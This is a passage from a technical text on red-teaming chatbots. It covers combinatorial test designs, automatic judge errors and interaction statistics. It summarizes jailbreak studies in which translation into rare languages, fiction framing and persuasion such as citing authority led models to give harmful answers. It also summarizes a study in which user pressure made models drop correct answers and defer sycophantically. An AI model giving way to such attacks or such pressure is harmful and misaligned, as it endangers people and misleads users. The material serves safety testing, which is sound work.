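Even a faithful prompt may need several runs. If a combination fails with probability *p* on each run, and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing at least one failure in *n* runs is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

| Failure rate per run | 1 run | 5 runs | 9 runs | Runs needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 97% | 99.8% | 5 |
| 30% | 30% | 83% | 96% | 9 |
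| 10% | 10% | 41% | 61% | 29 |
| 5% | 5% | 23% | 37% | 59 |
| 1% | 1% | 5% | 9% | 299 |

Five runs are enough to catch most combinations that fail often, but not those that fail rarely. Rare failures still matter if millions of people use the chatbot or an attacker can keep trying. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) sent 50 undisguised harmful requests to Llama 2, an old model. With one answer per request, their model-based judge found no harmful answers. With 100 answers per request, it found at least one harmful answer for half of the requests. One researcher's informal reading put that share at about 42%.

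The tester can spread the same number of runs across several different prompts for each row. If a combination fails 30% of the time on average and the tester has five runs, the chance of catching a failure depends on how much the wording affects the failure rate.

| How the 30% arises | One prompt, five runs | Five prompts, one run each |
|---|---|---|
| Every wording fails 30% of the time | 83% | 83% |
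| 60% of wordings fail half the time, the rest never | 58% | 83% |
| 30% of wordings always fail, the rest never | 30% | 83% |

Under these assumptions, running different prompts is never worse at detecting a failure than repeating one prompt, and it is much better if some wordings are safe and others are not. But a language model asked for five prompts may produce five near-copies, which are little better than repeats. A sensible compromise is to run several different prompts once each, then repeat the ones that fail to see how often they fail.

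### When judges disagree

This arithmetic assumes that the judge recognises a failure. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026) compares eight automatic judges on the same 1,040 responses to attacks on two Llama models. People had marked 48 of these responses (4.6%) as successful attacks, while the judges' figures ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%. The judges disagreed with one another on 112 responses, which included 39 of the 48 that people had marked as successful.

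A judge can get the overall rate roughly right while making many errors. OpenAI's moderation tool missed 35 of the 48 successes that humans identified and wrongly flagged 45 other responses. It therefore reported 58 successes (5.6%), not far from the human count, but only 13 of them were real. These errors matter particularly for covering arrays, because the tester wants to know which rows failed. After a wrong verdict, the tester investigates the wrong combination, even if another error cancels it out in the total.

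The measured success rate also depends on the cutoff. One judge scored responses from 1 to 5. Counting scores of 3 or more as successes gave a rate of 4.6%, while counting only 5s gave 1.3%. Testers should therefore fix the cutoff before they see the results.

### How false alarms accumulate

Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier, missed only three successes in the same comparison, but flagged 20 of the 992 responses that people had not marked as successes, a false-positive rate of 2%. If a tester used a judge with that rate on 100 rows with five runs each, it would mark about ten of the 500 answers as failures even if the model behaved perfectly. If the errors were independent, they would fall in nine or ten different rows. Each row in the chatbot grid contains ten pairs of values, so the tester would have to investigate nearly 100 pairs that had caused no failure.

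False alarms can outnumber real failures. Suppose five of the 100 rows contain a combination that fails 30% of the time, and the judge catches every real failure. The tester can expect to find about four of those five rows, along with nine false alarms.

Counting a row as failed only if at least two of its five runs fail would cut the false alarms from nine to fewer than one. It would also reduce the chance of catching a failure that occurs in 30% of runs from 83% to 47%. Counting a row as failed after a single failed run and having a person read each flagged answer is usually better, since there are only about 15.

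Requiring two failures also does little to filter out mistakes that a judge makes repeatedly. Nguyen and colleagues tested an attack that hides a harmful request inside a science-fiction story. A fine-tuned classifier found no successes in 150 cases, while a language model acting as judge found 56. The two may define success differently, but if either misreads fiction, it will probably do so on every run.

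### When a judge is worse in some languages

Errors that depend on an attribute are more misleading than random ones, because they can look like a weakness in the model. The clearest example comes from the same study by Nguyen and colleagues, who translated 50 harmful requests into Scots Gaelic, Hmong, Zulu and Guarani, sent them to three small models and translated the answers back into English. For each request and model, they counted an attack as successful if it worked in any of the four languages.

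| Judge | Successful attacks, out of 150 |
|---|---|
| Keyword matching | 144 (96.0%) |
| Fine-tuned classifier | 94 (62.7%) |
| Qwen3, a language model with written criteria | 4 (2.7%) |

Keyword matching counts an answer as a success if it contains none of the phrases on a list of typical refusals. When the researchers read 50 answers from one model, Vicuna, they found that 31 only translated the request back into English. Keyword matching counted these as successes because they contained no refusal, although they gave no help. Among the eight attacks in the study, translation ranked first under keyword matching and last under Qwen3. A tester who used keywords would have concluded that rare languages were the models' greatest weakness. Qwen3's figure of 2.7% may not be the true rate either, since nobody had checked its verdicts against human labels for this task.

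Language models also judge answers in some languages better than in others. Akinode and colleagues had three native speakers per language sort answers into harmful, refused and *deflected*, meaning that the model neither helped nor refused, often because it had not understood. The table shows how often three model judges agreed with the majority of the speakers.

| Judge | Swahili | Hausa | Chichewa | Yoruba | Igbo | Amharic |
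|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | 70% | 66% | 61% | 58% | 57% |
| Gemini 3.5 | 75% | 76% | 71% | 67% | 65% | 63% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 72% | 74% | 68% | 69% | 67% | 60% |

The newer judges did better in most languages but not in Swahili, and all three judges did worst in Amharic, the only one of the six languages with a non-Latin script.

If the true failure rate is *r*, and the judge catches a share *s* of real failures and wrongly flags a share *f* of acceptable answers, then the reported failure rate is *sr* + *f*(1 − *r*). In this invented example, the chatbot is equally safe in both languages.

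| Language and judge | True rate | Failures caught | False positives | Reported rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 5% | 90% | 2% | 6.4% |
| Swahili, with more false positives | 5% | 90% | 12% | 15.9% |
| Swahili, with more missed failures | 5% | 40% | 2% | 3.9% |

The same chatbot can therefore look more than twice as dangerous in Swahili as in English, or less dangerous, depending on which kind of error the judge makes.

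In *IndicSafeEval* (2026), which covers Indian languages, attack success rates from a language-model judge differed from human ones by only 5 to 9 percentage points, based on 100 answers per language. Even with similar rates, the judge and the people may have flagged different answers, as happened with OpenAI's moderation tool.

A model that does not understand a language can also look safe in it. *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (2026) reports an attack success rate of only 1% for Qwen3 32B in Yoruba, because the model understood almost none of the prompts. *TukaBench*'s "deflected" label helps reveal such cases. Across its models, moving from English to African languages raised the rate of harmful answers only from 15.8% to 17.2%. But refusals fell from 78% to 63% and deflections rose from 6% to 20%, a change that a judge with only two verdicts would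 mostly have missed.

Harmless requests in the same language provide another check. If the chatbot cannot answer those, its failure to answer harmful ones is weak evidence of safety. Wan and Wang applied a similar rule to their picture questions, counting failures only where the model had succeeded on the unaltered version.

To find out whether a judge is equally accurate for all values of an attribute, people have to label answers for each value separately. If a judge wrongly flags none of 50 acceptable Swahili answers, its false-positive rate could still be almost 6%. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below 2% takes 149 acceptable answers with none wrongly flagged, or about 1,200 across the grid's eight languages. A tester who cannot get that many labels can have speakers of each language read every flagged answer and a random sample of the rest. Reading the flagged answers removes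 false alarms, and the sample gives a rough estimate of how many failures the judge misses.

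## Tracing a failure to the attributes that caused it

The test results show which rows failed but not why. Grömping (2024), in *Implementing arrays for fault detection in R software*, treats these as separate questions. If every row of a covering array passes, and the same test always gives the same result, the tester can rule out any fault triggered by *t* or fewer conditions. If a row fails, finding the conditions responsible usually takes more work.

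In the nine-row example, suppose the chatbot fails whenever somebody asks for JSON in Swahili. Only row 7 (houseplants, student, Swahili, JSON) combines the two, so only that row fails. To list the possible causes, Grömping takes every combination in the failed rows and removes those that also occur in a row that passed. This rules out all four single values, since houseplants also appears in rows 8 and 9, student in rows 1 and 4, Swahili in rows 3 and 5, and JSON in rows 2 and 6, all of which passed. But each pair occurs only once in the array, so 11 possible causes remain, consisting of the six pairs in row 7, its four triples, and the row as a whole.

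Some arrays leave fewer candidate pairs after a failure. Grömping's example is a pairwise array of 56 rows for six attributes, each with between two and eight values. When two attributes have few values, each pair of their values appears in many rows, so the passing rows rule out most of these pairs. One candidate pair remains if only row 10 fails, and three remain if only row 36 fails.

### Changing one attribute at a time

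Four further tests settle the matter in the nine-row example. Each one repeats row 7 with a single value replaced.

| Attribute changed | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Topic | Train travel, student, Swahili, JSON | Fails |
| Persona | Houseplants, nurse, Swahili, JSON | Fails |
| Language | Houseplants, student, English, JSON | Passes |
| Format | Houseplants, student, Swahili, paragraph | Passes |

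The chatbot still fails without houseplants and without the student, so neither is necessary for the failure. Swahili and JSON are both necessary, because the chatbot passes without either one. Of the 11 explanations, only the pair of Swahili and JSON fits these results.

*Locating minimal fault interaction in combinatorial testing* describes this procedure under the name FIC and credits it to Z. Zhang and J. Zhang. It takes one test per attribute. Delta debugging, an older method, compares the failing case with one that passes. *Finding Failure Causes through Automated Testing* describes the failing case as a passing case plus a list of changes, and the method tests cases in between. Row 1 (bread baking, student, English, paragraph) passed and differs from row 7 in topic, language and format. If the tester changes only row 1's language and format to match row 7, the chatbot fails, so the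 topic doesn't matter. If the tester changes only one of the two, it passes. This takes three tests, compared with four for FIC. Delta debugging also allows a third verdict, "unresolved", which suits prompts that a filter blocks before they reach the model.

The four tests are reliable only if the outcomes are deterministic. Suppose Swahili with JSON fails in one run out of five. If the topic and persona tests are each run once, the chance that both fail is 4%. The other 96% of the time, at least one passes, and the tester wrongly concludes that the failure depends on houseplants or the student. Each of these tests would have to be run 14 times for a 95% chance of at least one failure.

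The failing row must also contain only one cause. Suppose the chatbot also fails when students ask about houseplants. The nine rows give the same results, because only row 7 contains that pair. But all four follow-up tests fail, because each change breaks up only one of the two pairs. It then looks as if no attribute matters. *Locating minimal fault interaction in combinatorial testing* points out that real programs often have more than one cause of failure.

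Finally, the replacement values must not cause failures of their own. The rows that passed reduce this risk, because they already contain every pair that a replacement adds to row 7, so only a new triple could cause a new failure. Suppose houseplants, English and JSON also fail together. The language test then fails, and JSON alone appears to be the cause. But rows 2 and 6 used JSON and passed, so the tester at least learns that this conclusion is wrong.

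### Arrays that identify the cause

Follow-up tests require a second round of writing and judging prompts, and a commercial model may have changed by then. Colbourn and McClary proposed two kinds of array that let the tester identify the cause from the first round. Both have a compact definition. Let ρ(T) be the set of rows that contain the combination T. An array that can identify one faulty combination of *t* values has to meet these conditions:

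- *Covering array:* ρ(T) is never empty.
- *Locating array:* ρ(T) is never empty, and no two combinations have the same ρ(T).
- *Detecting array:* ρ(T) is never empty, and no combination's rows all lie within another combination's rows.

With a locating array, each possible cause produces a different pattern of failed tests, so the tester can look up the cause from the pattern. *Finding minimum locating arrays using a CSP solver* (Konishi, Nakagawa et al., 2019) gives the example of a printer with four settings, each with two values. Five tests cover every pair of setting values, but if the third test fails, three pairs remain possible causes. A locating array of seven tests identifies any single faulty pair.

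For the bread-baking example, a locating array needs 16 rows instead of nine. No row can contain two pairs of values that appear in no other row, because both would produce the same pattern of failures. Suppose the array has *N* rows, with *N* below 18. Each of the six pairs of attributes has nine pairs of values, and at least 18 − *N* of those appear in only one row. Across all six, at least 6 × (18 − *N*) pairs of values appear in only one row, and each row can contain at most one of them. So 6 × (18 − *N*) cannot exceed *N*, and *N* must be at least 16. Konishi and colleagues found an array of that size.

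A detecting array needs at least 18 rows here, because every pair must appear at least twice. If a pair appeared in only one row, the five other pairs in that row would each appear everywhere the first pair did. The following 18 tests form a detecting array. Each filled cell is one test and gives the format to request, and a dash means no test.

| Topic | Persona | English | Spanish | Swahili |
|---|---|---|---|---|
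| Bread baking | Student | – | Paragraph | List |
| Bread baking | Nurse | JSON | – | Paragraph |
| Bread baking | Retiree | List | JSON | – |
| Train travel | Student | Paragraph | – | JSON |
| Train travel | Nurse | List | JSON | – |
| Train travel | Retiree | – | List | Paragraph |
| Houseplants | Student | JSON | List | – |
| Houseplants | Nurse | – | Paragraph | List |
| Houseplants | Retiree | Paragraph | – | JSON |

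Every pair of values appears in exactly two tests, and no two tests share more than two values. If the model always fails when Swahili is combined with JSON, the two failed tests share only those two values, because a student asks about train travel in one and a retiree asks about houseplants in the other.

The extra rows also help when there are more causes than the tester planned for. Under the rule in *Constrained Detecting Arrays* (Jin, Shi and Tsuchiya, 2021), a pair counts as faulty if it appears in at least one failed test and in no test that passed. With a detecting array, this rule flags every faulty pair, but it may also flag innocent ones. Suppose students who ask about bread baking also trigger a failure. Four tests now fail, and the rule flags three pairs: Swahili with JSON, student with bread baking, and student with Swahili. The last is a false alarm, which one more test can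 rule out.

The table compares the number of rows required. The sizes for a shopping app whose four attributes have 3, 2, 3 and 4 values come from Jin and colleagues. The minimums for the five-attribute chatbot grid follow from the counting arguments above.

| Attributes | Covering every pair | Locating one faulty pair | Detecting one faulty pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bread-baking example | 9 | 16 | 18 |
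| Shopping app | 13 | 19 | 24 |
| Chatbot grid | 100 | At least 130 | At least 200 |

*Optimum mixed level detecting arrays* (Shi, Tang and Yin, 2014) proves a general minimum size for detecting arrays. To identify up to *d* faulty combinations of *t* values, the number of rows must be at least *d* + 1 times the product of the *t* largest value counts. No such array exists if any attribute has *d* or fewer values. For example, whether the prompt says "please" is an attribute with two values. If Swahili fails both with and without "please", every Swahili row fails, so no arrangement of rows can rule out the pair of Swahili and JSON as a cause.

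Constraints can also make causes impossible to separate. In the shopping app, customers can pay by gift card only for domestic orders with same-day delivery. If all gift-card tests fail, testers can't tell whether the cause is gift cards with domestic orders or gift cards with same-day delivery, because the two combinations always occur together. Jin and colleagues exempt such cases from their definition. The ambiguity matters less in practice because users can't choose one combination without the other either.

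### Larger systems and more causes

Locating arrays stay fairly small when there are many attributes with few values. *Using simulated annealing for locating array construction* (Konishi, Kojima and colleagues, 2019) describes a search program that found a 26-row array for ten attributes with three values each. For 35 benchmark systems, the smallest arrays it found had between 21 and 102 rows. A network system with 75 attributes had previously needed an array with 421 rows, and the program found one with 333.

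Locating a faulty triple is much harder than locating a faulty pair. The program found arrays for only 11 of the 35 systems, mostly because it ran out of memory. For a system of 13 on-off attributes and five attributes with four values, the smallest array grew from 34 rows for pairs to 158 for triples.

Allowing for two causes makes the search harder still. *Faster Location in Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (Dougherty, Green and Kim, 2023) considers 20 attributes with three values each. These attributes have 1,710 pairs of values, which can form almost 1.5 million sets of two possible causes. To check an array directly, a program would have to compare each set with every other, making more than a trillion comparisons.

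Dougherty and colleagues avoid most of these comparisons. They start with an ordinary covering array and sort the possible sets of causes by how many rows each would cause to fail. Two sets with different counts cannot produce the same pattern of failures, so the program compares only sets whose counts are equal or close. A second program then searches for a few extra rows to separate the sets that still look alike. For ten attributes with three values each, they took under two minutes to build an array that can locate up to two faulty pairs. It has 72 rows, compared with 26 for an array that locates a single faulty pair. For locating one cause, their arrays were usually larger than the best known ones, so the method mainly saves computing time.

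*Adaptive* methods use each result to choose the next test, as in the four follow-up tests above. They can handle several causes without planning for all of them in advance. *Efficient and Guaranteed Detection of t-Way Failure-Inducing Combinations* (Arcaini, Gargantini and Radavelli, 2019) describes one that locates every faulty combination up to a size the tester chooses. In the bread-baking example, nine rows and four follow-ups make 13 tests, three fewer than a locating array needs, and if all nine rows pass, no follow-ups are necessary. The adaptive approach therefore seems the better default for chatbots, where a new prompt takes minutes to run. Locating arrays make more sense when each round takes days, for instance because translators have to prepare the prompts.

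Testers can also use what they already suspect about which attributes cause failures. Ji, Mak and colleagues (2024) criticise existing methods for ignoring test engineers' knowledge and for not estimating how probable each remaining cause is. Their method, BayesFLo, uses Bayesian statistics to address both problems. For example, if earlier versions of a chatbot had trouble with Swahili, a tester could give pairs that include Swahili a higher starting probability and check those first.

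### When failures are a matter of probability

All these arrays depend on the assumption that a test containing a faulty combination fails every time. Dougherty and colleagues relax this assumption slightly by requiring the patterns for different causes to differ in several rows. If they differ in at least three, a single wrong verdict cannot make a false explanation fit better than the true one. For ten attributes and up to two causes, this requirement increases the array from 72 rows to 111. It helps with an occasional mistake by the judge, but not with a pair that causes a failure in only one run out of five, because most of the rows containing that pair would pass.

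In that situation it makes more sense to estimate how often each combination fails. The tester runs several prompts for each row, records the share of failures, and fits a model of how the attributes affect it. The usual choice for yes-or-no outcomes is *logistic regression*:

ln[p / (1 − p)] = β₀ + Σ βᵢxᵢ + Σ βᵢⱼxᵢxⱼ

The terms have the following meanings:

- *p* is the probability that the response fails. The ratio p / (1 − p) is the *odds* of failure, and its natural logarithm is the *log-odds*.
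- *xᵢ* is 1 if the prompt has value *i* and 0 if it doesn't. Each attribute has a baseline value, such as English, which has no *x* of its own.
- *β₀* is the log-odds of failure when every attribute has its baseline value.
- *βᵢ* is the *main effect* of value *i*, meaning the change in log-odds when it replaces the baseline and all other attributes stay at theirs.
- *βᵢⱼ* is the *interaction term* for values *i* and *j* of different attributes. It is the further change in log-odds when both are present, beyond the sum of their main effects. The last sum runs over all such pairs.

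If only the combination of Swahili and JSON causes failures, the main effects of Swahili and JSON will be near zero and their interaction term will be large. A positive main effect of Swahili with no interaction would mean that Swahili makes failures more likely regardless of format.

Two problems are common. If a combination always fails or never fails in the data, its estimated log-odds is infinite, so the tester needs a version of the method that keeps estimates finite. Repeated runs of the same prompt are not independent evidence about a combination, so the statistical model should include a term for differences between prompts.

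### Why a minimal pairwise array is not enough

The regression for the bread-baking example has one baseline term, eight main effects and 24 interaction terms, or 33 in total. Nine rows provide only nine failure rates, which are too few to determine all 33 terms. Running each row a thousand times makes those rates more precise but doesn't add any new ones.

Leaving out the interaction terms would reduce the number of unknowns to nine, but the answer could be badly wrong. Suppose again that row 7 is the only row that fails. For each of its four values (houseplants, students, Swahili and JSON), one in three rows fails. No row with any other value fails. The model without interactions therefore attributes the failure equally to all four, although two of them are harmless and neither of the other two causes failures by itself.

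The chatbot grid has 456 terms: one baseline, 33 main effects and 422 interactions. Estimating them all separately takes at least 456 rows, so the 100-row pairwise array is far too small. A strength-3 array of 800 rows has enough rows, but a covering array only guarantees that each combination appears, so the tester would still have to check that its rows allow every term to be estimated separately.

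A *full factorial* design tests every combination of values and can separate every term, including those for triples. With Grömping's six attributes, that would take 3,360 tests, 60 times as many as the pairwise array. But it is the better choice for a few attributes, especially when the tester wants to know how much each one matters rather than whether anything fails. For example, after the nine rows and the follow-ups, the tester could run a full factorial design on the two suspected attributes, with many prompts for each of the four combinations of language (English or Swahili) and format (paragraph or JSON).

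A *fractional factorial* design tests a chosen part of the full set of combinations. Five attributes that are each on or off, such as misspellings and role play, have 32 combinations. A standard half consists of the 16 in which the fifth attribute is on exactly when an even number of the other four are on. These 16 rows are just enough to estimate the baseline, five main effects and ten pairwise interactions. However, the effect of each pair is mixed with that of a triple, so the tester has to assume that the triples have little effect. A pairwise covering array for the same attributes needs only six rows, but it cannot separate the 16 terms.

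A covering array is therefore the better design for searching many attributes for failures. A tester can start with one and then use a factorial design, which is better for measuring the effects of a few attributes.

### Whether two attributes interact depends on the scale

Even with perfect data, there may be no single answer to whether two attributes interact. Suppose a chatbot fails on 2% of prompts at baseline, on 10% when the prompt uses role play, on 10% when it cites an expert, and on 40% when it does both. A *statistical interaction* is a departure from the sum of the separate effects, so whether these attributes interact depends on the scale the tester uses to measure those effects.

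| What the tester combines | Prediction without interaction | Interaction, given the actual 40% |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage points | 2 + 8 + 8 = 18% | Strongly positive |
| Log-odds | 38% | Close to zero |
| Ratios of failure rates | 2 × 5 × 5 = 50% | Negative |

The baseline log-odds of failure are ln(0.02 / 0.98) = −3.89. Each attribute alone raises them to ln(0.1 / 0.9) = −2.20, an increase of about 1.69. Adding both increases to the baseline gives −0.50, or a predicted failure rate of 38%. The actual rate of 40% has log-odds of −0.41, so the interaction term in the regression is only about 0.1.

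Two testers with the same four numbers could therefore disagree, one reporting that role play and expert citations are far more dangerous together than their separate effects suggest, and the other that they don't interact. Percentage points seem the most useful for estimating harm, because 22 extra failures in every 100 prompts matter whatever the log-odds are. Log-odds have an advantage for describing how the attributes work, since they keep predictions between 0% and 100%.

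An interaction can also appear on the log-odds scale when there is none in percentage points. The chatbot in the earlier example failed on 2% of English requests for a paragraph, 5% with Swahili, 4% with JSON and 7% with both, so the percentage-point increases added up exactly. Adding the effects in log-odds instead predicts a failure rate of 9.7% with both. The observed 7% is lower, so the interaction is negative on that scale.

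The scale also affects how much data the tester needs. With 100 independent prompts for each of the four combinations in the role-play example, the estimated interaction would be about 22 percentage points, with a margin of error of roughly 13 points. On the log-odds scale, the estimate would be 0.1, with a margin of error of about 1.7, so the data would be compatible with a large interaction in either direction.

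Some interactions appear on every scale. If role play and expert citations each leave the failure rate at 2% but together raise it to 40%, neither has an effect alone, so the predicted rate for the two together is 2% on every scale. An interaction also appears on every scale when an effect changes direction, for instance if role play raises the failure rate without an expert citation but lowers it with one. A tester who wants to claim that a failure needs a combination should therefore report the failure rates with neither attribute, with each alone, and with both, and not only the interaction term.

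## Whether language model failures depend on attribute combinations

The claim that a language model's failures depend on combinations can mean three things. The table illustrates each with invented failure rates for a chatbot.

| What the claim means | English, paragraph | Swahili, paragraph | English, JSON | Swahili, JSON |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failure rates differ between cells of the grid | 2% | 5% | 4% | 7% |
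| Language and format interact statistically | 2% | 5% | 4% | 20% |
| Some failures appear only when the values meet | 0% | 0% | 0% | 20% |

When the rates differ, the separate effects may add up, as in the first row, and tests of one attribute at a time then predict the rate for Swahili with JSON. An interaction makes that prediction wrong, but those tests would still find some failures. They would miss the problem completely only if the failures require both values, which is the case covering arrays are designed for.

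Most published studies show that failure rates differ. Fewer test for interactions, and very few check whether removing one attribute value makes a failure go away.

### Risk category, language and persuasion

*IndicSafeEval* has one of the larger grids. It starts with 30 harmful questions in each of ten risk categories. GPT-5.1 rewrote every question once for each of six persuasion techniques, and Google Translate translated the results into Hindi, Bengali, Marathi and Punjabi. Five open models of 4 to 24 billion parameters answered the resulting 7,200 prompts, and Gemini 2.5 Flash judged the answers.

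Attack success rates differ between combinations of attributes. Averaged over models and techniques, attacks succeeded 39% of the time for hate speech in Punjabi and 82% for high-risk government decisions in Hindi. Attacks that cited an authority succeeded in 71% of cases, and those that invited the model to confirm an existing belief succeeded in 57%. Language mattered most for Llama-3-Nanda, a model trained mainly on Hindi and English, which gave harmful answers to 68% of the Hindi prompts but 23–38% of those in the other three languages.

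The developers did not fit a statistical model with interactions, but their tables contain patterns that the factors' separate effects cannot explain. The figures below compare two techniques on two models, averaged over the four languages. "Misrepresentation" means passing the request off as creative or academic work.

| Model | Risk category | Misrepresentation | Citing an authority |
|---|---|---|---|
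| Sarvam-M | Malware | 96% | 79% |
| Sarvam-M | Political lobbying | 39% | 91% |
| Gemma 3 4B | Malware | 92% | 75% |
| Gemma 3 4B | Political lobbying | 75% | 94% |

Misrepresentation was the better technique for malware but the worse one for lobbying. In Llama 3.1 8B, the effect of language also reversed between categories. Switching from Bengali to Marathi raised the model's rate for financial advice from 19% to 76% but lowered its rate for illegal activity from 78% to 64%.

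These contrasts are among the most striking in a large set of tables, and a few would stand out by chance, but chance is unlikely to explain a gap of 52 points with 120 prompts on each side. A more serious concern is that GPT-5.1 may have softened the lobbying requests when it disguised them as creative work. If so, both models received milder requests, and the interaction comes from how GPT-5.1 wrote the prompts, not from the models being tested.

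Persuasion also raised the success rate much more on some models than on others. Compared with asking the same questions plainly, it raised the rate by 32 points on Gemma 3 4B and 39 points on Qwen3 8B, but by only 11 points on Llama 3.1 8B. Llama already answered more than 60% of the plain questions in Marathi and Punjabi, which left less room for an increase. The difference between models could shrink or vanish if measured on another scale.

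### A factorial experiment on manipulative prompts

The most detailed test for interactions comes from An, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLMs Vulnerable to Preference-Undermining Attacks (PUA)?*. They studied whether pressure from the user makes a model give up a correct answer. One attribute was the system prompt, the operator's standing instructions, which told the model to put either accuracy or the user's satisfaction first. The other four were styles that the user's message could include or leave out:

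- *Directive control:* the user orders the model to obey and not to argue.
- *Personal derogation:* the user suggests that an unwelcome answer would prove the model stupid.
- *Conditional approval:* the user promises to keep using the model if it answers as the user prefers.
- *Reality denial:* the user forbids the model to mention outside facts that contradict them, and tells it to treat their version of reality as correct.

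An and colleagues tested six models on all 32 combinations (2 × 2⁴) of two system prompts and four on-off styles. They used multiple-choice questions from an English and a Chinese benchmark, which together contain about 30,000 questions. The models were GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Qwen3-Max and three open Qwen3 models, all of which newer releases have since overtaken.

They measured two outcomes. *Factuality* is whether the model picks the right option. To measure *deference*, they added a hint that the user believes a particular wrong answer and had a judge model decide whether the response gave in to it. They then fitted a logistic regression to each outcome for each model, coding every attribute as −1 or +1, so switching an attribute on changes the log-odds by twice its coefficient. The table gives some of the deference coefficients. A positive number means the model gives in more often, and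 "n.s." marks estimates that are not statistically significant.

| Model | System prompt that favours satisfaction | Reality denial | Directive control | System prompt × reality denial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | +1.13 | +2.34 | +0.95 | −0.26 (n.s.) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.59 | +0.10 (n.s.) | −0.30 | −0.54 |
| Qwen3-Max | +0.35 (n.s.) | +0.25 | −0.27 | −0.57 |
| Qwen3 32B | +0.81 | +0.63 | +0.31 | +0.04 (n.s.) |
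| Qwen3 14B | +0.85 | +0.61 | +0.28 | +0.14 (n.s.) |
| Qwen3 8B | +0.82 | +0.79 | +0.48 | −0.14 (n.s.) |

Reality denial had the strongest effect of the four styles in GPT-5 and the open Qwen3 models. In GPT-5, it multiplied the odds of giving in by about 109 (e^(2 × 2.34)), and its factuality coefficient was −1.80. In the open Qwen3 models, the factuality coefficients were between −0.48 and −0.67. The system prompt mattered more than reality denial in those three models. Some of reality denial's effect may be obedience, because its text includes a request to answer as if the user were right.

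Directive control made GPT-5 and the open Qwen3 models more likely to give in, but made Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-Max less likely to. It also raised factuality in those last two models (+0.40 and +0.17) and lowered it in the other four. A tester therefore can't assume that a style that is dangerous for one model is dangerous for another.

The interactions differ just as much. In Gemini 2.5 Pro, reality denial multiplied the odds of giving in by about 3.6 when the system prompt favoured accuracy, and by about 0.4 when it favoured satisfaction. These effects nearly cancel, so a tester who looked only at the main effect of 0.10 would conclude that reality denial has no effect on this model. The system prompt also interacted significantly with directive control (−0.38) and conditional approval (−0.36). An and colleagues suggest that some hidden moderation may dampen the effect of the styles, but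 they cannot test that with their data.

In the open Qwen3 models, none of the twelve interaction terms for deference was significant and all lay between −0.15 and +0.15, a pattern that An and colleagues call near-additive. In the 32B model, for example, reality denial multiplied the odds by 3.3 under one system prompt and 3.8 under the other. The evidence for near-additivity is weaker than it looks, because it does not rule out a large interaction. One estimate for the 14B model was −0.14 and not significant, so its 95% interval must extend to about −0.29 or beyond. An interaction of that size would make a style's odds ratio three times as large under one system prompt as under the other. An interval that wide is also surprising for a study with so many questions.

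Near-additivity doesn't hold for factuality either, where all three open models had significant interactions between the system prompt and both reality denial (−0.22 to −0.32) and directive control (−0.11 to −0.25). Whether the attributes interact therefore depends on which failure the tester measures, even when the models and styles are the same.

The study supports the claims that rates differ and that attributes interact, but it tests only some of the possible interactions. The regression has ten terms: a baseline, five main effects and the four pairs that join the system prompt to a style. A full model of the 32 configurations would add 22 terms for the six pairs of styles, ten triples, five groups of four and one group of all five. The published coefficients therefore cannot show, for instance, whether insults make reality denial more effective, or whether any three attributes have an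 effect that their pairs do not explain.

### Other experiments that test for interactions

Jadhav, La Placa and colleagues (2026), in *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation*, asked five OpenAI models to solve 164 programming problems under 27 prompts, covering every combination of three output formats (free, JSON or XML), three personas and three levels of urgency. For each combination of a format, a persona and an urgent tone, they added the three separate effects to the rate for the plain prompt and compared the sum with the actual rate.

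On GPT-4o mini, all eight combinations did worse than predicted, by 7.6 percentage points on average. The largest shortfall was for JSON with an expert persona and moderate urgency, where the model was predicted to solve 85.4% of problems but solved 73.2%. GPT-4o fell short by 4.2 points on average, while GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini did slightly better than predicted. The analysis excludes the fifth model, o3-mini, because it did so badly on the plain prompt.

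GPT-4o mini solved 73.8% of the problems with the plain prompt, and combining the constraints mostly cancelled the gains that JSON and urgency had brought separately. Jadhav and colleagues nevertheless describe the shortfall as a hidden failure mode. They also call it a three-way interaction, although it includes any interactions between pairs of constraints.

Nor are the eight shortfalls eight separate pieces of evidence. Written out, each one is

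actual rate − format alone − persona alone − urgency alone + 2 × plain prompt.

The plain prompt's score counts twice in each of the eight results, so if it solved five fewer problems than a slightly different plain wording would have, all eight would be about six points too low. The significance tests don't rule this out, because they compare pairs of prompts, such as the best single constraint with the worst combination, and do not test the interaction.

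Evidence of an interaction is more convincing when an attribute's effect reverses direction. *The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface* (2026) reports a two-by-two experiment on recall, or how often models flag what they should. On Gemini 3 Flash with a neutral system prompt, security-minded wording in the user's message raised recall from 52.8% to 67.4%. With a security-minded system prompt, the same wording lowered it from 98.5% to 85.7%. A ceiling near 100% could explain a smaller gain but not a loss. Gemini 2.5 Flash showed the same pattern, with a smaller loss. This is a clear interaction but not a combination failure, because the model missed most when neither prompt mentioned security.

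*SameFact* (2026) measures how strongly safety-relevant facts change a model's first action, under two framings and two sets of available choices. The interaction between framing and choices was 12 percentage points in Qwen, 19 in Gemma and 28 in Mistral. The rates for DeepSeek imply an interaction of about 24 points in the opposite direction.

Some attributes seem to have additive effects. *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* (2026) describes an experiment that translated two parts of each prompt, the "operation" and the "request", separately into Chinese or Spanish. Translating the operation lowered refusals by 6 to 8 points in three of four combinations of model and language, while translating the request had no detectable effect. Only one of eight tests for an interaction between the two parts was significant. In DeepSeek, translating both parts into Spanish lowered refusals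 by 4.7 points less than the separate effects would predict. The experiment found no interaction in Gemini. This is the best evidence that attributes can combine without interacting, though both attributes were translations and might be expected to act alike.

Interactions do not seem to weaken steadily as models improve. GPT-4.1 combined constraints better than GPT-4o, but in the experiment on manipulative prompts, the large commercial models Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-Max had stronger interactions for deference than the small open models. The models in these studies differ in many other ways, so neither comparison isolates the effect of capability.

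### Failures that need several values together

In *M³-Test*, Wan and Wang found failures that appeared only when they changed both the picture and the wording. A few other studies give partial evidence of such failures.

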